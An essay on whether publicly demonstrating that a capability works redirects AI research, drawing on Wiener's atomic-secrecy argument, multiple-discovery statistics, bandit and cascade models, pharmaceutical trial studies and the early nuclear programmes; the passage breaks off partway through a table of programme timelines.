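# Does demonstrated feasibility drive the direction of AI capability research?

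## What does it mean to say that a demonstration sets the direction of research?

A feasibility demonstration publicly shows that a capability can be built, whether or not the builders disclose how they did it. Writers on technology often credit such demonstrations with redirecting whole fields, as other groups drop what they were doing and follow the one that succeeded. In artificial intelligence (AI), they have said this about systems from the perceptron, a simple learning machine of the 1950s, to the chatbots and agents of the 2020s.

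Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made this point in "Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy", chapter 7 of the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He wrote that the largest single piece of information anyone can make public about atomic explosives is that they exist. In his view, a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer takes a different attitude to it and is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer".

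Wiener reasoned by analogy with codebreaking. The most important thing a codebreaker can know is that a message is not gibberish, which is why senders mix meaningless strings of characters in with their real traffic. A physicist working on an unsolved problem similarly worries that it may have no solution, and the explosion of the first bombs removed that worry. Wiener concluded that the one secret the United States might have kept was that the bomb could be built. Because talent and laboratories were so widespread, he thought others would need "merely a few years" once they knew this. He gave no measurement to support the fifty per cent, which is best read as a figure of speech. The timetables of the later nuclear programmes are a better test of his claim than the analogy.

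### Entry, speed and method

"Setting the direction of research" covers three separate effects. A demonstration may bring new people and money to a problem (entry), help those working on the problem finish sooner (speed), or lead them to adopt the approach that succeeded instead of another (method). Any of these effects can occur without the others.

A success can draw more groups into a line of research without speeding it up, for example when a dozen groups start and then all wait for the same scarce input. In AI that input is often money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A laboratory without that sum gains little from knowing that such a system works, unless the knowledge also helps it raise the money.

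A demonstration can speed up research without drawing in new competitors. Suppose three laboratories are working on a problem and nobody else can afford to. When one succeeds, the other two can drop their fallback projects and commit to the problem. Wiener's fifty per cent is strictly a claim about this kind of effect, since it concerns a scientist who is already attacking the problem, though he assumes that new countries would join in when he writes of a "few years".

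A demonstration can change groups' methods without changing whether they enter the field or how fast they work, as when they replace their own design with the winner's. This can leave them worse off if the winner's design is inferior and later investment builds up around it until switching is impractical (lock-in). A demonstration can also affect entry and speed while leaving method largely unchanged, which is what Wiener expected for the bomb. He called the rivals' future success "quasi-independent", meaning that they would know the goal was reachable and find much of the route themselves.

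A demonstration can also drive researchers away. In academic science most of the credit goes to whoever is first, so a published success is a reason to work on something else. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the innovation researcher Matt Clancy describes a natural experiment by Lück and colleagues. When the US patent office began to publish applications 18 months after filing, instead of waiting until it granted the patent, later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent. It seems that some inventors saw that an invention already existed and worked on something else. Where coming second still has value, as in an arms race or a product market, a demonstration presumably attracts people instead.

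### Four kinds of showing

The word "demonstration" is as vague as "direction". OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, is a clear example of a feasibility demonstration. GPT-4 is a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which words come next and can therefore write. In its technical report, OpenAI gave test scores but withheld nearly everything else, including the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the data and the training method. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) quotes OpenAI's stated reasons, which were competition and safety. Rivals learned that a model could reach those scores, but very little about how to build one that did.

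Method disclosure means publishing how a capability was built. Google researchers did so in 2017 when they published the transformer, a network design with an "attention" mechanism that helps a model give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. Most leading general-purpose models now use this design. A competent outsider could build a transformer from the published description, whereas OpenAI has not published enough detail for an outsider to build GPT-4.

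A market demonstration shows that people will use or pay for something already known to be feasible. Wiener gives an example in the same chapter, while arguing that copyright law does not prevent a stream of inferior films from following a hit. Studios already knew that such films could be made, and the hit showed them that audiences would pay to see them. In AI, feasibility has been demonstrated before a market was found. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* that the company had released the trained GPT-2 model for anyone to use and "not that much had happened". By the time of GPT-3, he said, the company had something it thought impressive but could not work out what to do with it. This is one executive's recollection about uses for the technology, and it is not evidence of what other laboratories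 were starting in private.

Lastly, there are natural existence proofs, which are cases in nature that show a function is physically possible without showing how to engineer it. Birds did this for flight, and brains do it for intelligence. Such cases help only slightly with method. The "neurons" in an artificial neural network, for example, were only loosely inspired by biological brains. Natural existence proofs also explain timing poorly. Every generation of researchers has had brains to study, so brains cannot explain why researchers rushed into one kind of AI in a particular year.

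The difference matters because Wiener's claim is only about the effect of knowing that something has been done. If rivals follow a success whose inventors also published the method, or one that also made a lot of money, that is weak evidence for his claim.

### What was coming anyway

Suppose a rival matches a new capability eighteen months after its unveiling. The rival may have started work because of the news, or it may already have been a year into the project. Claiming that the demonstration influenced the rival means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the demonstration, which nobody observes. The difference in timing is called counterfactual acceleration, or how much earlier something happened than it otherwise would have. Wiener made a guess of this kind about the atomic bomb. He thought that without the war, Americans would probably not have had to worry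 about atomic radiation for another twenty years.

The main reason to expect small accelerations is multiple discovery, in which separate groups independently arrive at the same result. Robert Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) notes that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 cases in 1922. Such cases suggest that a discovery becomes close to inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. In 1961, the sociologist had gone further, arguing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). The historian John Hedley Brooke sums up this idea by calling single discoveries "forestalled multiples", meaning that others would have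 made the same discovery if someone had not made it first.

Wiener had experienced a multiple discovery himself. During the Second World War, an integral equation of a type he had helped to solve came up in three unrelated military projects, each under its own secrecy. The projects could not share results, so the equation had, in effect, to be solved three times. The solution therefore did not depend on any one group, but by his estimate the secrecy delayed the work by six months to a year, and probably much more. The later groups would have reached the solution sooner if someone had told them about it. However, they lacked the method as well as the news that a solution existed.

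Merton himself qualified the idea that discoveries are inevitable. We know which scientists made the same discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed, so we do not know how many people, of what ability, must work on a problem before its solution becomes likely. Critics cited in *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) add that the idea leaves out discoveries made only once and neglects chance and the particular training and passion of individuals.

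There are also some numbers. A list of famous coincidences shows only that coincidences happen, as Clancy points out, so he looked for studies that count them. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through, the risk per project is about 2.5 per cent. A near-census of structural biology, the field that works out the shapes of proteins, gives 2.9 per cent. Now let $p$ be the chance that somebody else makes a given discovery in any one year. If $p$ stays constant, the chance that nobody makes it in $T$ years is

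$$(1-p)^T.$$

Suppose $p$ is 2 to 3 per cent and $T$ is 20 years. If a typical paper had never been written, the probability that nobody would have replaced it in that time is between 54 and 67 per cent.

People who talk about demonstrations don't mean typical papers, though. Researchers crowd around problems that look important beforehand. In the structural biology data, the most sought-after group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If $p$ rises from 2.5 to 10 per cent, as in Clancy's hypothetical example, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12 per cent and the average wait for a replacement, $1/p$, falls from 40 years to 10. Clancy concludes that the fragile discoveries are those whose importance nobody could see in advance.

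Demonstrations should therefore accelerate a field most where few people had believed the capability possible or worth having, and least where everyone already wanted it and thought it within reach. This prediction depends on the assumption that $p$ holds steady, which Clancy himself doubts.

### What would count as evidence

A project that began before a demonstration did not begin because of it. Start dates are therefore the clearest evidence of whether a demonstration prompted a project, but they don't show whether it changed the project's speed or method. Organisations seldom publish these dates. Structural biology is unusual because researchers deposit each finished protein model in a shared databank, which typically keeps it confidential until publication. This let Hill and Stein identify, in their near-census, when two teams had independently been working on the same protein.

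Participants can say why they started, but they have reasons to slant their answers. Merton found biographies that describe a scientist as indifferent to priority and later show him claiming it. One says this of the surgeon William Halsted, then some twenty pages later includes a letter in which he claims to have anticipated a colleague's work by five or six years. Another approvingly quotes a eulogy saying that the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot never thought to claim priority, then shows him claiming it thirty pages later. Scientists like to have been first, or at least independent, so their testimony probably understates what they owed to others. An executive who wants a larger budget may instead play up a rival's success. Testimony that goes against the speaker's interest is better evidence than either of these.

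Departures from a prior trend can be measured without relying on anyone's account. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose work Clancy also reviews, used the First World War to measure one. The war cut each side's scientists off from the other's journals and conferences, and the share of citations going to enemy papers fell by 85 per cent. They then measured how similar the titles of papers were. Before 1914, an American paper's title was about as similar to the closest title from Germany and its allies as to the closest American one. During the war, American titles became less similar to those from Germany and its allies each year. This suggests that seeing other people's results affects what scientists choose to work on, but the study cannot separate the effect of learning that something was possible from the effect of learning the methods, because the same journals carried both.

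The most telling cases are demonstrations that stayed hidden or were ignored. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist, left many findings unknown at his death, and others made them again without his help, so those findings did not depend on his having shown them. But a case from Cold War mathematics suggests that lack of access to earlier work can hold research back. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem, asking everyone in the country who might know the answer, before he found that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems. Publication alone does not guarantee influence, however. Merton describes published findings that nobody noticed and that entered the science only after someone rediscovered them.

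### The AI terms, and a baseline

Applying these tests to AI requires a few more terms. A model learns through training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections in a neural network, called its weights or parameters, to reduce its mistakes. Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model, counted in floating point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare systems. Scaling laws are measured regularities that relate a model's error to its size, data and training compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines them as observed relationships, so they are not guaranteed to hold. But a laboratory that trusts them has grounds to expect a better model before any rival has shown one.

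An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Releasing one lets outsiders check and use the capability themselves. It does not necessarily disclose the method, since the developer can keep the training data and procedures private.

Some of what looks like imitation in AI research must result from falling compute requirements. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites studies which found that the compute needed for a given benchmark accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months, a fall of roughly five to sixteen times over three years. A capability that only the richest laboratory can afford today therefore soon comes within reach of poorer ones, with or without a demonstration.

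Falling compute requirements are unlikely to fully explain how other developers catch up with the leader. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, which is less time than the compute requirement takes to halve. In that time, falling requirements alone would let developers catch up only if they could already afford more than half of the leader's compute. The others must have had further help, such as cheaper hardware, a growing budget or something they learned from the leader, and the length of the gap doesn't show which.

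## Why would one success change what everyone else works on?

The usefulness to rivals of knowing only that something worked depends on what they believed before and how many approaches they still have to search. A success can also change what people work on for reasons that have little to do with feasibility. For example, it can lead some researchers to switch topics and others to follow them, or it can attract investment to one method.

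### The value of knowing that an answer exists

Suppose a laboratory can think of ten methods for building some capability. It puts the chance that exactly one of them works at 20 per cent, and thinks that otherwise none does. It has no reason to prefer any of the ten, so its first try has a 2 per cent chance of success. If the first five tries fail, the chance that one of the remaining methods works falls to

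$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8} \approx 0.11,$$

and the next try has about a 2.2 per cent chance. The figure barely moves because each failure leaves fewer methods to search but also makes it likelier that none of them works.

Now a rival shows that one of the ten works, without revealing which. A laboratory that has not started has a 10 per cent chance of success on its first try, five times its chance before the news. A laboratory that has already failed five times has a 20 per cent chance on its sixth try, nine times its chance before the news.

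Whether the news changes anybody's behaviour depends on how much success is worth compared with the cost of a try. If it is worth 30 times the cost, a try is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 3.3 per cent. The laboratory would never start before the news, but afterwards it would keep going until it found the method. If success is worth 100 times the cost, the laboratory would have tried all ten methods anyway, if necessary. When one of them works, the laboratory finds it after 5.5 tries on average, with or without the news. A demonstration therefore helps most those who would have given up or never begun. A laboratory that would have kept searching anyway finishes sooner only if the news persuades it, or its funders, to test several methods at once or to move people over from other projects.

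The same example gives Wiener's "fifty per cent" a rough meaning. Information is measured in bits, and each bit halves the possibilities. A laboratory that goes from a 20 per cent belief that some method works to certainty gains $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, and finding out which of the ten it is provides another $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$. Learning only that some method works therefore provides about 41 per cent of the total. That share would be exactly half if the laboratory had started from a 10 per cent belief, and less than a tenth if it had started from 80 per cent. However, bits are a poor measure of work, because a laboratory that knows which method to use still has a lot to do to get it running.

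This assumes that the winning method is on the laboratory's list and that the laboratory could afford to use it. If the rival needed a computing cluster that nobody else can pay for, its success is weak evidence of what works on a smaller budget. The news also helps less when the list is longer. With 1,000 candidate methods instead of ten, it raises the first try's chance of success only from 0.02 to 0.1 per cent. The brain's example helps engineers so little for the same reason, because it leaves a list of possible methods with no known end.

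### When everyone watches everyone else

The laboratory in that example learned only from its own failures. Research groups also watch each other, so each has a reason to let others pay for the experiments. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses this as a game. A "bandit" is a slot machine, and each of $N$ players has one with two arms. The safe arm pays a steady income $s$. The risky arm is either good for all the players or bad for all of them. If a player works on it full time, a good arm pays out at random times, on average $\lambda$ times a year, giving an average income $g$ higher than $s$. A bad arm never pays. Every player can see what the others try and the results. The paper gives the example of oil companies exploring a new site, where the first strike by any company shows all of them that the site is worth drilling.

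Let $p$ be the players' shared belief that the risky arm is good, and $K$ the total effort they put into it. Over a short time $dt$, a good arm yields nothing with probability $1 - K\lambda\,dt$, whereas a bad arm yields nothing for certain. As long as nobody succeeds, Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) gives

$$dp = -K\lambda\,p(1-p)\,dt.$$

Until someone succeeds, belief in a risky project falls faster when more laboratories are trying it, because their combined lack of success is stronger evidence against it. Suppose five laboratories start with a probability of $p = 0.5$ that the project is good, and that each laboratory working on a good project would succeed once every five years on average. If all five work on it full time without success, $p$ drops to 27 per cent after one year and 12 per cent after two. One success at any laboratory raises $p$ to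 100 per cent, and all five then put all their resources into the project.

How long they keep trying depends on whether they act together. If $N$ players cooperate, they should stop when $p$ reaches

$$p_N^* = \frac{\mu s}{(\mu + N)(g - s) + \mu s}, \qquad \mu = \frac{r}{\lambda},$$

where $r$ is the rate at which they discount future income. Take a good project that pays twice the safe income and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. A laboratory on its own would stop at 25 per cent. Five laboratories working as a team would go on down to 8.3 per cent, since each experiment informs all of them. But when the five act separately and follow the same strategy, their effort dwindles to nothing as belief falls towards 25 per cent, exactly where one laboratory alone would have stopped. If the project is in fact good, they miss it one time in three, while the team would miss it one time in eleven.

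Players start free-riding only after $p$ has fallen. While $p$ is high, they all work on the risky arm, so a success draws no one new to it. A success draws the most players once $p$ is low and they have returned to safe work. As in the search example, a success matters most when the field is discouraged, but here the field is discouraged partly because each group was waiting for the others.

In the 2005 model, nobody keeps experimenting longer than they would alone in the hope of drawing others in. A pioneer can bring others back only by succeeding, and after a success it has nothing more to learn from them. According to *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), this "encouragement effect" occurs only if the pioneer's efforts make others more likely to return and the pioneer benefits when they do. Both conditions could hold in AI, where a laboratory with a half-working system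 may benefit when outsiders build tools for it and learn its methods.

Several of the model's assumptions fit AI research badly:

- Laboratories announce successes and keep many failures to themselves. Outsiders' beliefs therefore fall more slowly than the equation implies, and several groups can go down the same dead end.
- The players have identical machines, whereas AI laboratories have very different budgets. Das, Klein and Schmid (2019), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, gave two players different technologies for exploring the risky option. The total amount of experimentation was the same in every equilibrium, but the expected time to an answer differed.
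- One player's success takes nothing from the others. AI companies compete for customers and staff, which makes waiting more expensive.
- The success rate $\lambda$ stays fixed. In AI it rises with compute, so a method that failed on old hardware may work on new hardware, and belief in it can recover without any demonstration at all.

The changing success rate is probably the most damaging of these, because it makes a failure weak evidence against a method that might only have needed a bigger computer.

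### Following the crowd

Groups can also learn from what others choose to do, without seeing any results. The standard account is *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). The paper defines an informational cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice, after seeing what earlier people did, is to copy them regardless of the person's own information.

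Suppose laboratories choose in turn between methods A and B. Each has run a private test that identifies the better method two times in three, and each can see the earlier choices but not the earlier test results. The first laboratory follows its own test. The second makes the same choice if its test agrees, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both chose A, the third should choose A even when its own test favoured B, because the two choices together outweigh one test. The fourth laboratory learns nothing new from that choice, so it is in the same position as the third, and so is every laboratory after it.

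With these numbers, the laboratories settle on the worse method 29 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a single laboratory relying on its own test. Almost all the information in the later tests therefore goes unused. If a hundred laboratories pooled their results, most of the tests would favour the better method more than 99 per cent of the time.

A feasibility demonstration can start a cascade towards the wrong method because it shows that method A works without showing that it beats method B. Once a few respected groups have switched to A, others may drop B despite their own encouraging results with it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews thirty years of research on cascades and notes that learning can stop completely in one.

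Cascades are also fragile, because the consensus rests on very few tests. Ohio State University lecture notes on the 1992 paper describe how a little new public information can switch a whole population to a different behaviour, such as eating oat bran or drinking red wine. In AI, published results and shared benchmarks should break many cascades early, since researchers can see how well the alternatives perform. The cascade argument applies more strongly to very expensive training runs, which few groups can repeat and whose internal test results outsiders never see.

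### What drug companies do with a rival's result

The best measurements of how firms react to each other's research come from the pharmaceutical industry, where companies register their trials publicly and usually announce when they end a project. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014, each pairing a drug with a disease. All had reached phase II, typically the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. He compared projects whose rivals had just failed with projects of the same age, aimed at the same disease, whose companies had received no such news.

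In an average quarter, companies ended 1.2 per cent of the drug projects still running. This rate rose by 109 per cent over the two quarters after a rival drug for the same disease and with the same biological mechanism failed. It rose by 17 per cent after a drug with the same mechanism failed in a different disease, and did not measurably change after a drug with a different mechanism failed in the same disease.

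A rival's exit leaves more of the market for everyone else, so firms that cared only about competition would have been keener to continue. The firms that quit did so because they learned something about their own drugs from the rival's failure. Krieger found no significant rise in terminations in the three quarters before the news, which is evidence against the possibility that drugs with the same mechanism were failing independently at about the same time. Some companies have also cited a competitor's failure as their reason for stopping. After Incyte announced in 2018 that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug and cited that failure.

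Companies with better evidence of their own responded less to a rival's failure. Those with projects in phase III, the last and largest stage of testing, did not respond measurably when a rival failed in phase II. This fits the search example, in which outside news is most useful to whoever is least sure. But the study covers failures, so it is no guide to how strongly companies would respond to a success. One success can settle whether something is possible, while one failure only slightly lowers belief that it is.

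*Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, an undated working paper by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, examines whether companies start more drug trials after their rivals succeed. In any given month, a company has roughly a 1 per cent chance of starting a phase II trial of a particular drug. That chance is 1.65 percentage points higher when rivals have one standard deviation more successful phase II trials of drugs with the same mechanism. An equal increase in successes among drugs in the same therapeutic class is associated with a 1.08-point lower chance, although this estimate is only weakly significant. These are associations, but they suggest that a success attracts other companies to the technology while deterring them from the market.

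The paper also reports signs of the waiting that Keller and colleagues' model implies. After a US rule tightened the duty to publish trial results in 2017, the share of completed phase II trials with results out within two years rose from 68 to 78 per cent. The median length of a phase II trial rose from about 700 days to about 900, and the share of phase I trials with a follow-up within a year fell from almost 70 per cent to under 50. Trials with non-industry sponsors also published more but showed much less sign of slowing down, as one would expect if companies were waiting to learn from competitors. Cunningham and colleagues call their before-and-after comparisons suggestive, because rising costs or changes in how companies run trials could have had the same effect. Krieger assumes that companies do not wait like this, since delay uses up patent protection.

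How surprising the demonstration was also matters. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) linked drug candidates to molecularly similar drugs that came later, and found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful successors. Copying a rival's choices is different from learning from its results. A study of how companies select drug projects, summarised by Cambridge Judge Business School, in effect advises them against joining a cascade. It recommends disregarding a rival's decision to move a drug into phase I or II until the rival has completed phase II successfully.

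AI differs from drug development in ways that could make the response to a rival's success stronger or weaker. A drug company that starts late has years of compulsory testing ahead of it, while an AI laboratory can begin a new training run within weeks if it has the hardware. On the other hand, a drug's mechanism is usually public, so companies can tell which approach worked for a rival, but AI laboratories can't tell this from a demonstration if the method isn't disclosed.

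### How a choice becomes hard to reverse

Belief and imitation can explain why a field rushes into a method, but they explain less well why it stays with that method after good evidence for an alternative has appeared. The economist Giovanni Dosi addressed this in 1982 with the idea of a technological paradigm, adapted from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A technological paradigm is a pattern for solving a selected set of problems using selected scientific principles and materials. Engineers who adopt one make steady improvements within it and mostly stop looking at technologies outside it. On this view, a first success gives engineers a model to work from, and so affects which problems they think are worth solving.

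In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how increasing returns can turn a small early lead into permanent dominance. A technology has increasing returns when each adoption makes it more valuable to the next adopter, because users improve it and others build tools for it. Suppose half of all laboratories naturally prefer method A by 3 points, the other half prefer method B by 3 points, and each adoption adds 1 point to a method's value. The laboratories choose one at a time, in random order. Each picks its natural favourite unless the other method is at least four adoptions ahead. Once either method has that lead, every later laboratory chooses it.

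If methods A and B start even, each has a 50 per cent chance of taking over. If a well-known demonstration gives A two early adopters, its chance rises to 75 per cent. These odds don't depend on which method would be better after long development, so the field can lock in to the worse one. Lock-in requires that returns keep increasing and switching stays expensive. A power company with a light-water reactor can hardly convert it to another design, but an AI laboratory can often run a different kind of model on the chips it already owns. Lock-in should therefore be weaker in AI, except where chips, software and training data all suit a single approach.

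Dotan and Milli (2020) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that something like this has happened. They focus on the "model type", a family of methods such as decision trees or deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Researchers commit to a model type when they take its success on some problems as a sign that it will succeed on many others with more work. They then choose problems on which it still does badly, and try to solve them by adjusting it instead of trying another type. They also push for the data, hardware and software it needs. When many people commit to the same type, those resources become available to everyone, making that type the easiest for newcomers to use. For example, Facebook's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow are software packages that made deep learning models much easier to build.

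Dotan and Milli's main case is the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and a deep learning system won by a wide margin. One research team had already won four computer vision contests with deep learning between May 2011 and September 2012, but those wins had nothing like the same effect. Dotan and Milli think the size of the ImageNet database was an important reason for the difference. ImageNet had about 1.5 million images, while the 2010 edition of an older and better established contest had about 20,000. The ImageNet winners also wrote that their results would improve with faster processors and bigger datasets, which showed others how to make further progress.

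They also claim that deep learning's win changed how researchers judged methods, as well as which method they preferred. More researchers came to judge methods by their accuracy when data and compute are plentiful, the conditions in which deep learning does best. Methods that need less data then looked worse than they would have under the old standards. This is a conceptual argument based on one case, and it doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Processors were getting faster and datasets larger anyway, so deep learning might later have outperformed other methods under the old standards too.

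### Promises that come before any proof

Some sociologists of technology doubt that a demonstration has to come first. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who helped found the sociology of expectations, argued in the 1990s that promises alone can direct research. Researchers promise a capability to win support. If funders and competitors take the promise seriously, they plan around it, and researchers then have to deliver what was at first only a possibility. This can happen before anyone has built anything, as long as each party expects the others to act on the promise.

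The usual example of a self-fulfilling forecast is Moore's law, which predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular interval. Chipmakers invested to keep up with the forecast partly because they assumed their competitors would, and this investment helped make it come true. A scaling law could have a similar effect in AI if laboratories use it to raise money for their next model.

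The weakness of this view is that promises are easy to make and most lead nowhere, so it doesn't explain why funders believed one promise and ignored ten others. Often the reason will be an earlier, partial demonstration. In that case, funders may choose which promise to back based on a working prototype, even if the promise itself affects when they provide the money.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

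Nearly all of these explanations predict that AI research will become more concentrated, so measuring concentration cannot distinguish between them. They differ in who switches to the successful line of work, when they switch, and what makes the switching stop.

If one success changes what others work on by convincing them that the problem can be solved, news of it should be enough, even when the method stays secret. Groups that had given up or never started should enter soon afterward, and they should try a variety of methods, since they know only that some method works. A success that most experts already expected should have little effect. It would count against this explanation if a field moved only after somebody published the method, or only after customers started paying.

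If research groups are free-riding by waiting for others to succeed, their effort should decline before the first success as failures accumulate, most of all where groups can see each other's results. After the success, effort should jump at every group that was watching. If every group works at full effort until the breakthrough, they were not free-riding.

In a cascade, groups respond to the number and reputation of those who have already moved, even when no new result has appeared. Some will abandon a method that their own tests favoured. They should also leave the new method quickly when modest contrary evidence appears. This is the sharpest contrast with lock-in, where a field keeps its method even after a public demonstration that another is better, and moves only when switching becomes easier, for instance because new hardware suits the alternative. The order of events also matters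 under lock-in, because the other method would have won if it had come first.

If promises drive research, spending and hiring should start rising before the demonstration, with no clear break on the day it happens. Both would also rise beforehand if falling costs were bringing the capability within everyone's reach. Telling these explanations apart requires documents from the time, such as grant applications, budgets and internal memos, that record what people thought they were paying for.

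## Did knowing that the atomic bomb worked help other countries build it?

Wiener believed that a scientist who knew the atomic bomb worked was about halfway to building one. The history of the first five nuclear powers suggests that the news influenced governments' decisions to build a bomb, but there is little sign that it made them build it much faster. The history is also more complicated than Wiener's account, because physicists in several countries thought a bomb was possible years before anyone tested one, and Soviet spies supplied much more than the news that it worked.

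### What governments knew before August 1945

Soviet physicists were among the leaders in the study of fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, a team from RAND, an American research organisation, judged Soviet nuclear physics of 1939 and 1940 as advanced as any country's. In February 1941 the Soviet physicist V.A. Maslov was already urging the defence ministry to organise military work on atomic energy (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941).

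Whether a bomb was feasible depended largely on how much uranium it would need. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that it would take kilograms rather than tons. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton reached the same conclusion in the Soviet Union in 1941, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). Both pairs had built on the same published paper by Peierls, so their discoveries were not fully independent. Peierls later recalled wondering whether he should publish that paper.

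The British government asked a group of physicists, the MAUD Committee, to check Frisch and Peierls's argument. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb could be built in time to affect the war. Britain decided to go ahead and shared the report with American scientists. Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research, briefed President Roosevelt that October and won his approval to explore the idea. According to Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Bush had also set up three National Academy of Sciences committees in turn, and went to Roosevelt only when the third said a weapon could be built in a reasonable time. The first nuclear programme therefore began with calculations and a mistaken belief that Germany was also racing to build a bomb.

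The same calculations reached Moscow within months. A spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to a summary of Holloway's research by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), and the MAUD report itself followed in October. Nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the report was disinformation.

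Missing publications were another clue. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and had classified their results, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Flerov was right, but he could infer only that foreign governments thought the subject worth hiding. They had not yet achieved a chain reaction, let alone a bomb. The letter probably would not have made a difference by itself, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, since Stalin was also receiving intelligence about the British and German work.

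On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a directive setting up a project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, read the MAUD report that autumn and wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. So three years before the explosion, the Soviet Union already had some of the information that Wiener thought the explosion had given away.

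### What changed after Hiroshima

The Soviet project stayed small for the rest of the war. In a September 1944 letter in the Wilson Center's archive, Kurchatov pleaded with Beria for more support. Holloway estimates that about a thousand people or fewer were working on the project in early 1945. In May 1945, as the war in Europe ended, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff.

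The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later, Stalin signed a decree that turned the Soviet bomb project into a crash programme. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the west of the country. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working for the programme, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

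In May 1945, Soviet physicists asked for only a modest expansion, even though they had years of intelligence and the war with Germany was over. The expansion approved three months later, after Hiroshima, was far larger. An existing trend or the end of the fighting in Europe can't easily explain the difference, so it is strong evidence that Hiroshima changed Soviet priorities.

Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked, but it also showed that the bomb could destroy a city and that the United States was willing to use it. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), the sociologists of technology Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi attribute the sudden Soviet shift both to the proof that the task was "not impossibly hard" and to the perceived threat from the West. Stalin had both reasons at once, so we can't tell from the timing how much each one mattered.

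The German physicists' reactions show more clearly how the news changed scientists' beliefs. In 1942 Werner Heisenberg had asked the armaments minister, Albert Speer, for so little money that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious. At the end of the war the Allies held Heisenberg and several colleagues at Farm Hall, a house fitted with hidden microphones. When the BBC reported the Hiroshima bomb at six o'clock, Heisenberg suggested that some dilettante had fooled the Americans. By the nine o'clock news the group accepted that the bomb was real, but Heisenberg was still unclear about how much material one needed. The news had convinced him that a bomb was feasible without showing him how to build it. Historians disagree about whether he had earlier misjudged the problem or had not wanted to solve it.

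The French had known since 1945 that a bomb was feasible, but many people thought such a programme too ambitious for any country except a superpower. MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the British test of October 1952 undermined that belief, and the French government committed itself to a bomb in 1954. Since Britain was no threat to France, the effect of the demonstration is easier to separate from the effect of a military threat than in the Soviet case. The British test showed France that a country with similar means could build a bomb, which the American success had not shown. MacKenzie and Spinardi think China's test of 1964 carried a similar lesson for developing countries. The French evidence is still only the order of events and historians' interpretation of it. The programme also faced strong opposition at home, so the timing of the decision must have depended on French politics too.

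### Were the later programmes faster?

Later programmes took at least as long as the first, though they might be expected to have been faster if the news had saved a lot of work. The table gives each programme's length counted from MacKenzie and Spinardi's start date, and also from the earliest government decision to pursue or investigate a bomb.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years taken | Earliest decision | Years from that decision |
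|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | July 1945 | about 3 | October 1941 | just under 4 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | August 1949 | 4 | September 1942 | about 7 |
| Britain | 1947 | October 1952 | about 5 | summer 1941 | about 11 |
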